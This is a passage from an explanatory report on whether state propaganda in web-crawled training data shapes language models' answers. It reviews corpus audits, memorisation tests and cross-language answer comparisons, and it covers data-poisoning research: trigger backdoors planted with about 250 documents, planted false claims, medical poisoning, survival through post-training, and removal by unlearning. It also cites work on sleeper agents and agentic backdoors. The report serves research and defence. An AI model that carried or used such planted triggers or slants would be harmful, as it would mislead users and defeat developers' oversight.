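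The count also misses state-made text that appears on other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carried such narratives too. The sample came from search results, not a training corpus, but a corpus audit that looks only for listed domains has the same weakness.

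Matching the text itself can find copies wherever they appear. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* used this method to match 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public corpus, to state-coordinated media. That is about eight times the share that Li and colleagues found in Chinese by matching domains. Copying explains only part of the gap, because the corpora and definitions also differ.

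In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report finding anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian training text for a model of 34 European languages that they built at the Latvian company Tilde. They found it even after blocking sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and then removed about 5% of their Russian documents by topic. To their knowledge, no developer had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda before. If they are right, earlier models trained on any state text that passed the general quality filters.

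### Did a model train on it?

DFRLab tried to infer from a model's behaviour what it had trained on. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been through post-training and so continues whatever text it receives. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the rest of the article. A model that has never seen the article might write something plausible on the same subject, but it is extremely unlikely to reproduce several sentences word for word.

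| Text tested | Presence in Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 with a false story about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages archived during 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages archived without their text | Not reproduced |
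| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary | Readable on Glassbridge sites | Almost word for word |

The RT result is strong evidence that the article's text was in Meta's training data, but it doesn't show where Meta got it. Ordinary deduplication would have removed some of the 17 copies. Common Crawl made five releases in 2023, so a developer who removed duplicates within each release, as FineWeb's developers do, would have kept at most five copies from that year. The model may have learned the article from those copies, or from versions on other sites that differed enough not to be removed as duplicates.

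The CGTN result is even harder to trace. The broadcaster also issued the press release through PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements to many sites, so Meta could easily have collected it without using any Glassbridge pages. The model also recalled the phone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to Glassbridge, but companies publish such details widely for business reasons.

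The failures are even less informative, because a model can train on a text and still be unable to recite it. Bergmanis and colleagues tested their own model, which has 30 billion weights, on 965 documents that they knew it had trained on. They gave it the first half of each document and compared its continuation with the second half. Only 51 of the continuations closely resembled the original, and 36 of those were translations or computer code. The other 15 included an Estonian medical document that occurred several times in the training data, and English and French web pages from which the model repeated only boilerplate, such as headers, word for word. The Doppelgänger result is therefore weak evidence for DFRLab's inference that Meta may not have trained on the Doppelgänger pages, and for its conclusion that the operation has made little progress in compromising LLMs.

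Larger models memorise more, so failing to recite a text is slightly stronger evidence that it was absent from the training data for Llama 3.1 405B than for the Tilde model. Even so, Meta could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages, once each, without this test detecting it. Reciting a text also does not show that a model would present its claims as true. A model might recite the RT article when given its first sentence and still describe the biolabs claim as false when asked about it.

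The test couldn't detect text from the Pravda network. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and almost a year later Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the network's English site. DFRLab says it can't yet measure how much of the network's text models have memorised, because no suitable base model is both large and recent enough. Its statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore rests on evidence about RT and CGTN, which are openly state-run, rather than about the Pravda network, whose growth it documents.

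### Does it change the answers?

Li and colleagues measured how state media affects models' answers when it is retrieved at the time of the question, not when it is used in training. They tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) on 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in English and the languages of the countries that claim them. For each question, software searched state media articles and added the closest matches to the model's input. The model then had to choose a country, for example whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine.

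They varied which articles the software could find. In one setup, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian state media. In another, every question drew on articles from all the countries with a claim. They also compared the outlets' English articles, which are aimed at foreign readers, with articles in the countries' own languages.

To measure bias, they checked the answers against Wikipedia. Let *C* be the rate of agreement with Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* the average rate in the other claimants' languages. The bias is

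(*C* − *N*) / *N*.

If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% of the time in the other languages, its bias is 100%. When Llama and Command-R received only the English-language articles of the country whose language the question used, their bias exceeded 100%. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. The English articles may be more slanted, or the models may pick up a slant more easily from English. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

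Mixing articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages and reduced bias for every model. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Overall, state media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and more in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles made them agree more in 7 of 8 settings.

Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of factuality, but the test's design produces part of the contrast. A model given Wikipedia text will naturally agree with Wikipedia more often, and the claimants to a disputed territory disagree about what the right answer is. The bias result is more persuasive because it shows that the same question can get different answers depending on whose state media the model is given. However, the software could retrieve only state media, whereas a chatbot that searches the open web would usually find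 other sources too. The setup is closest to reality for languages in which one government publishes much of the available news. Li and colleagues have yet to repeat the test on newer models.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for effects on answers without adding any retrieval themselves. They asked popular Western chatbots open questions, such as "Tell me about Xi Jinping", in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was the same in both scripts, so translation couldn't explain differences in the answers.

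Ahmed and colleagues compared the models' answers in Simplified and Traditional characters, using a classifier that distinguishes text that has passed through Chinese censorship from other text with 91% accuracy. In every model they tested, the Simplified answers resembled censored text more closely than the Traditional ones did. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described camps and genocide when asked in Traditional characters. Anthropic's models showed the least difference.

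This is the pattern one would expect if the models had absorbed the censored mainland web, which includes much more than state media, such as private blogs whose writers avoid forbidden subjects. But the researchers could not see the training data, so the link to censorship is an inference. People who write in the two scripts may also differ in their opinions for other reasons, and a developer's post-training may work better in one script than the other. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without the censored text.

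## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Researchers who run poisoning experiments build the training data themselves, so they know which texts they planted, how many, and what else the data contained. If the trained model behaves oddly, they can usually tell why, which auditors of finished models can't do. In most of these experiments, though, researchers plant something much simpler than propaganda, usually a backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears.

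### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published the largest experiment of this kind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard rule of thumb, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and trained each configuration three times. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

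The behaviour they planted was narrow. When the input contained a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise it was supposed to write normally. To detect gibberish they used perplexity, which turns the training penalty from pretraining into a more readable number:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token in the text. Fluent text has a low perplexity, while a value of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1%. The researchers gave the models 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

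With 100 planted documents, the attack failed in every model. With 250, it worked at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, although planted text made up the largest share of its training data. In a chart published by Anthropic, that model's perplexity had risen by about 240 at the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the difference between model sizes mostly disappeared.

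The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. Across planted shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many planted texts the model had seen. The model needed more planted texts when many arrived in the same batch, the group of texts it processes before each adjustment of its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

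The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows. They caution that other formulas could fit the same range of data.

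### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier experiments measured the amount of planted text as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%. An attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more as models grew, and the amount would soon become impractical. The table compares the two rules, assuming planted documents average 1,680 tokens, as Souly and colleagues' did.

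| Training data | Documents that make up 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

If an attacker must plant a fixed percentage of the training documents, poisoning Olmo 3 would take nearly as many documents as the 3.6 million articles that the Pravda network published in 2024, by one estimate. If the number needed is the same for a corpus of any size, one person could write enough documents in a few weeks, and larger corpora would be easier to poison because they draw on more sources that an attacker could reach.

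Wikipedia shows how much depends on which rule is right. Zhang and colleagues argued that a dose of 0.1% was practical because an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the training data for an earlier Olmo model. Together these make about 0.27% of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. The same tampering would now reach about 0.004% of documents, far short of 0.1%, but in a corpus of 3 billion documents that is still more than 100,000 of them. (A share of documents isn't quite a share of tokens, so the comparison is rough.)

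The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion weights. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found, in experiments that planted gibberish and a switch into French, that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changed with both its size and how far its training had progressed. "Near-constant" may therefore fit the models that Souly and colleagues trained but be a poor description of much larger ones.

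An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If planted pages survived at Olmo 3's average rate of a little over 1%, an attacker would need about 20,000 of them in the archive for 250 to reach the model. Distinct pages in English would probably survive at a higher rate, because much of the loss came from removing duplicates and pages in other languages.

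At the same average rate, about 500 of the 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl would end up in a similar mix, twice as many as were needed in the experiment. But we can't tell from the experiment what those pages would do.

### Why 250 articles are not enough to change a belief

DFRLab cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of "even very large" models. A model with 13 billion weights isn't very large, and the Llama model that DFRLab tested has about 30 times as many. More importantly, the poisoned models behaved normally unless someone supplied the trigger. Nolan (2025), writing for *Fortune*, mentions the trigger but says that the planted files can teach "unexpected or harmful" behaviour. Souly and colleagues got models to comply with harmful requests only by planting examples in fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely reach. Sackley,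 in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, compares poisoned data to drops in a water pipe that "spread everywhere", but the effect didn't spread in the experiments, where Pythia's scores on standard tests hardly changed after poisoning.

A simple calculation shows why a trigger is so much easier to plant than a belief. Suppose that a model is learning how to continue a certain kind of sentence. In the corpus, *k* planted pages continue it one way and *h* honest pages continue it the other way. If the model gives the planted continuation a probability of *q*, its total penalty on these pages is

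−*k* log *q* − *h* log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when

*q* = *k* / (*k* + *h*).

Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probability of repeating the planted claim towards the planted pages' share of the text on that point, however large the rest of the corpus is. The table applies this to 250 planted pages and hypothetical numbers of honest pages.

| | Trigger phrase | Contested subject | Obscure subject |
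|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pages on the point | 0 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Planted pages | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Probability of the planted continuation | 100% | 2.4% | 96% |
| The same, with ten times as many honest pages | 100% | 0.25% | 71% |

Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so no clean page teaches the model a different continuation, and adding clean text doesn't change the number of planted documents needed. The attacker needs only enough for the model to learn the pattern, which took between 100 and 250 in the experiment. On the contested subject, by contrast, the attacker would need 10,000 pages to make the two continuations equally likely, and 100,000 if the corpus grew tenfold, which is the same percentage of the corpus.

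Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of planted text by clean text. Both explanations could be true.

The 2.4% figure could be too low for some questions, because real models do more than count pages. A model can learn that one kind of site makes a claim and another denies it, and then continue text from each in its own style. A question phrased in one side's vocabulary might therefore bring out that side's answer even if the other side has written far more. Post-training also affects which answer a user sees.

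Planting 250 articles could matter when the subject is obscure. If only ten honest pages on it exist, the planted articles would still outnumber them even if the honest pages multiplied tenfold. Such a scarcity is a data void inside a training corpus, and it makes the choice of subject at least as important as the number of articles.

### Experiments that plant false claims

Zhang and colleagues tried to change what models treat as true without using a trigger. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and planted answers to 100 comparisons. Half of the answers compared products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half were factual errors, such as California being larger than Texas. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The largest model generated a response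 to a user stating that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

However, the experiment used a large amount of planted text, 100 million tokens or 0.1% of the data. If the researchers spread it evenly, each claim got about a million tokens, more than twice the total in the 250-document attack. They tried smaller amounts only for gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show how little text is enough to plant a false claim.

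The test also favoured the attack. Its questions were new versions of the planted ones, and the attack counted as successful if the model gave a higher probability to a prepared answer with the planted claim than to one without it. A news article about a war is much less like a user's question, so the model would have to carry the claim over from an article to an answer. An experiment with 6,400 documents of Chinese state news comes closer to that situation.

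In early 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* that used a far smaller dose. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a "significantly greater risk of medical harm".

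That dose is one token in 100,000, a hundredth of what Zhang and colleagues used for false claims. The two results are compatible because the attack concentrated on selected medical topics. If a topic took up 0.01% of the corpus, planted text equal to 0.001% of the corpus would be a tenth of everything written about that topic.

A dose of 0.001% is still much larger than 250 documents. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, it would be 2.6 million tokens, six times the amount Souly and colleagues planted in their largest model's training data. In Olmo 3's mix, it would be 59 million tokens, or about 35,000 documents of the length they used.

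"Significantly" may mean only that the change was unlikely to be due to chance, without indicating how much more harmful the answers became. Carew, a physician who reviewed the work for other doctors, considers the use of a single training dataset an important limitation. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about propaganda than the gibberish study, because its planted text made false claims.

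### Does the effect survive post-training?

Few people use a model straight from pretraining, so an attack matters mostly if it survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues trained their poisoned models on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, two standard post-training steps, and three of their four attacks survived.

| Behaviour planted at 0.1% | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
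|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered responses |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | Yes | Persisted, and more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety, though the answers were often incoherent |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The gibberish attack also survived when planted text made up 0.001% of the data. At 0.0001%, or one token in a million, it no longer clearly worked. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the data that Olmo's developers used for the full versions, and they regard their work as an approximation of commercial training.

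The attack on safety training failed, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), backdoors inserted through fine-tuning survived later safety training, especially in larger models. The difference may arise because planting a behaviour directly in a finished model gives the attacker much more control than leaving pages on the web for a crawler to find.

In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German, since switching into German stood in for bad behaviour. After 2,000 such examples, Pythia almost never responded to the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%.

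This was an unusually easy case for the developer, because the examples addressed the planted behaviour directly. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted couldn't write them. Even so, the study doesn't demonstrate an attack that would survive a company's real post-training, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites them, alongside Zhang and colleagues, as showing that planted behaviours survive both steps of post-training, but only Zhang and colleagues' work supports that. The 2026 paper addresses a harder question, whether pages planted on the web can make an AI agent carry out an action on a computer after all the training that agents go through.

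Text that contains no trigger can also have lasting effects when there is a lot of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data contained different text about AI systems and their behaviour. The resulting differences in the models' tendency to misbehave persisted through post-training. Further training on quiz questions and computer code, which a company might use to improve a model's skills, generally left misbehaviour at its post-training level. This is closer than a backdoor to the effect that people fear from state media, because it came from the general character of a large body of text. However, the study concerned how models behave, not how they describe disputed events.

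### Can a developer undo poisoning without retraining?

DFRLab states that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* says more cautiously that mitigation "may require" retraining from scratch. Retraining is the only sure remedy, but a developer may not need certainty, and several cheaper measures weakened planted behaviour in experiments.

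More training on clean data is the simplest of them. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language switch worked less and less often. The decline was slow, and its speed depended on how the planted texts had been distributed, though the researchers couldn't determine why. In their fine-tuning experiments, a backdoor planted at the start almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

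Post-training can be faster, as the German-language test showed, but it works best when the developer knows what to correct. False claims about politics are easier to find than backdoors, because a developer can't test for a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows. Anyone can ask a model whether the United States ran biolabs in Ukraine, notice a bad answer and write better examples. Small slants spread over thousands of subjects are harder to catch this way, because someone would have to think to ask about each one.

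Correcting a model's answers may also hide what it learned rather than remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier evidence that post-training often suppresses unwanted knowledge and behaviour without robustly removing them. In the paper's own test, nothing resurfaced after further benign training, but someone who deliberately retrains an open model could get a different result.

Another approach is machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it loses what it learned from chosen examples. *RapidUn* (2025) describes a method for removing backdoors that uses a set of poisoned examples for the model to forget and a set of clean examples, three times as large, to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can easily assemble the first set. A company that suspects propaganda in its training data would first have to find the pages, as it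 would to retrain without them.

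## Does state media in the training data change a model's answers?

State media in training data probably does change a model's answers. The best evidence, which concerns China, comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, six studies that Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. Most poisoning experiments plant gibberish or invented claims, but this team used real Chinese news. They searched for it in an open training corpus, tested whether commercial models could recite it, trained an open model on it, and compared models' answers in different languages. They concede that each study on its own has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

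The news came from two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these scripts on instruction. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The researchers call both "state-coordinated" media because the state wrote or selected the articles.

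### How far official wording spreads

The researchers compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, 189 million documents drawn from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they listed every run of five consecutive words and counted the runs that the two had in common. If no run repeats within a document, their measure is

similarity = *s* / √(*m* × *n*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of runs in the two documents and *s* is the number they share. They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents of equal length reach 0.2 when they share a fifth of their runs, while a page 25 times as long as an article reaches it only by containing the whole article. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying.

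By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated media. The rate was between 3% and 24% for documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and highest for those about the Communist Party's plenary meetings. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Some of this difference is expected, because a page that uses the formal name of a party meeting is probably quoting an official report. But a model also learns how people write about the party from those pages.

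Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. Blocking every such site would therefore remove only about an eighth of the matches. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and one for reading novels. Most matching pages shared only passages with a state article, and the researchers think the main cause is standard official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet.

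Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers for general readers, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in the corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares documents from any site that share text with state media to documents from Wikipedia's own web address, which make up 0.04% of the Chinese text. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text the same way they had looked for state text, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which gives a fairer ratio of about 12.

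The 1.64% figure may also understate the amount of state media in general. When the researchers ran the same test with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, China's largest state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news, the match rate was higher than for the state-coordinated collections. Rates also vary between the crawls that make up CulturaX. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, mC4 had the highest, at 2.1%.

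### What commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They used a statistical method to select the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending.

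GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and completed the ordinary phrases at the same rate or lower. When the researchers tightened the limit from 40% to 20%, the rate for state phrases fell by about half. They also checked whether the state phrases were easier to guess. In a sample of the corpus, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases should have been harder to complete.

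This is good evidence that the models trained on official language, but weaker evidence that they trained on particular articles, since a model could learn a slogan from any of the thousands of pages that repeat it. So the researchers also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles, and report that models could recite some of these too.

The models in the paper are now old, so the researchers repeated the test on ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found considerably higher rates. However, *Memorization Evidence*, the page describing this test, lists changes that make the increase hard to interpret. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the software searched the whole continuation for the best match instead of checking only its beginning. A longer continuation gives more chances of a match. The newer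 models were also told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state and ordinary phrases within a single model is safer, and state phrases were still matched at least as often.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text affects answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on news that the state controls but had not scripted, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third copy on ordinary Chinese web text, after removing anything resembling state-coordinated media. They trained each copy on 64,000 documents and saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version the same post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

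GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama model without the extra pretraining, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. If there were no difference, each model would give the more favourable answer 50% of the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table paraphrases answers to two of the questions after training on 64,000 documents.

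| Additional training | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections in China fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Ordinary Chinese web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |

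The answers to the first question, which the paper highlights, are in the expected order. On the second question, the model trained on other state-controlled news was the most critical of the four, so individual answers don't follow the averages closely.

The experiment is persuasive because the researchers controlled what each copy of the model read. If the scripted articles had only taught the model to write better Chinese, the ordinary web text should have had the same effect. But the ordinary text also produced a gain, which suggests that part of the shift is unrelated to the scripts and may come from censorship or from the opinions of people who write in Chinese. The gap between scripted and other news is also a little uncertain, because topics such as "local politics" are so broad that the two sets could contain quite different stories.

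The order of training is a bigger problem. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, with no other text mixed in, and models tend to be influenced more by recent text than by text from early in training. CulturaX has nearly 500 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 articles that were enough in this experiment, but they are scattered among 186 million others. Adding documents at the end also doesn't show what would happen if a company left them out of a normal training run. The researchers say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely it imitates commercial training.

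The researchers reproduced the result with Llama 3.1 8B, but the additional training had less effect when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Companies do far more post-training than this, in many languages, which may further weaken the influence of state media.

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and carried over less to Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. If mainland text also affects answers in traditional characters, the comparison by Ahmed and colleagues of answers in the two Chinese scripts would understate its full influence.

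### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in this way, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They translated the answers to hide their original language, then asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

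The researchers extended the test to more models, using GPT-4o or Claude Opus as the judge. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The better models showed a stronger tilt, so improving general ability doesn't seem to remove it. Asking in Chinese also made several models' answers about Russia and North Korea more favourable, but had no clear effect on answers about Britain or the United States. The researchers used a sample of human judgements to correct for the automated judges' mistakes, and the results barely changed.

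Researchers' questions may not resemble those of ordinary users, so the team took 822 questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese-language WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 47% of users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. Any slant could therefore also reach people who read the writing without knowing that it came from a chatbot.

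DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions, whether the researchers asked in Chinese or English. This difference between developers was more consistent than the difference between languages within an American model. DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese rules on AI, whereas any influence on GPT-4o would have come through text that OpenAI collected.

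All these percentages show how often one answer is more favourable than another, not by how much. A model that added one mildly complimentary sentence to every Chinese answer could score close to 100%. So the 75.3% result doesn't mean that three-quarters of GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese were propaganda, or even that any of them contained a false statement.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and again had a model choose the more favourable answer. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without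 Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

In countries with little press freedom, such as Vietnam and Turkmenistan, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the country than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly less so. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results. The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

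The researchers have since repeated this test on current models. They report a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the favourability of answers in the national language relative to English. A straight line based on press freedom would therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the variation between countries. The pattern has evidently persisted through two years of new models, and in Good Authority they show it for GPT-5.5 alone.

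This result is encouraging for their argument, with some qualifications. The researchers ran the replication themselves, although they have published the code for others to check. They also added China, which has one of the lowest press freedom scores, bringing the total to 38 countries. Unlike the original study, the replication leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the page that sets out the method. This removed only 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the questions DeepSeek refused are probably the most sensitive ones.

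A high correlation across countries also can't show that state media caused the difference. The study used press freedom as a stand-in for the amount of state media text the models had trained on in each language, and countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways.

### Other reasons an answer might change with the language

The study found no tendency for models to flatter the freest countries in their own languages, which is evidence against the explanation that models adjust their answers to please users. A model that has learned to be agreeable might avoid criticising Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, because the user is probably Vietnamese, but it should then also flatter Norway in Norwegian. Agreeableness could explain the results only if users in less free countries expected more deference, or if models had learned to respond as if they did.

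Models also write less well in languages with little training text, and a weak answer may be vague and polite. That could produce a false pattern, since Turkmen and Tajik are small languages from countries with little press freedom. However, Icelandic and Estonian are small languages too, and their speakers live in countries with a freer press. The researchers asked about the United States and China in each national language. If models were simply more polite in some languages, their answers about these two countries should have been more favorable as well. In general they weren't, though answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of less free countries. This check used only 30 questions per language, so it could miss a small effect.

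Post-training is harder to rule out. As with the two Chinese scripts, a developer's corrections may work better in one language than in another, so answers could differ even if the original training text was equally slanted in both. This doesn't contradict the researchers' account, since there would still have to be a slant to correct, but it means the difference between two languages reflects both the slant and the correction.

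Censorship is probably the most important complication. Where journalists can't criticise the government, the national language contains fewer critical pages, whatever the state itself publishes. A model that repeats claims in proportion to their share of the training text will become more favourable to the government whether the state adds praise or deletes criticism. Only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of scripted news. The comparisons between languages measure the effect of the whole media environment, so they support the paper's title better than they support a claim about state media articles in particular.

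For the same reason, developers couldn't solve the problem by translating every question into English before answering it. This would make answers consistent across languages, but as Waight and colleagues point out, it would only hide a symptom of the influence on the training data. Users could also lose local knowledge that exists only in their own language.

### Influence without intent

All of these results could have occurred without any government thinking about AI. Newspapers printed almost all the scripted articles before ChatGPT existed, so the officials who wrote them were almost certainly addressing Chinese readers. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that any government deliberately tried to influence LLMs in the past. They were writing about their own study, and the leaked Russian plans to "train" AI platforms are evidence of such an attempt elsewhere.

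Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most if it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Propaganda departments routinely do the first two.

An institution can meet these conditions without spreading propaganda. The researchers ran a smaller test with 41 distinct official vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, and their results suggested that public health authorities also influence what models say in a country's language. If so, the same process that makes a model echo a ruling party can make it give parents the right local advice. A developer who filtered out all text from powerful institutions would also lose that useful influence.

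### When a question in Russian did not bring out the Kremlin's line

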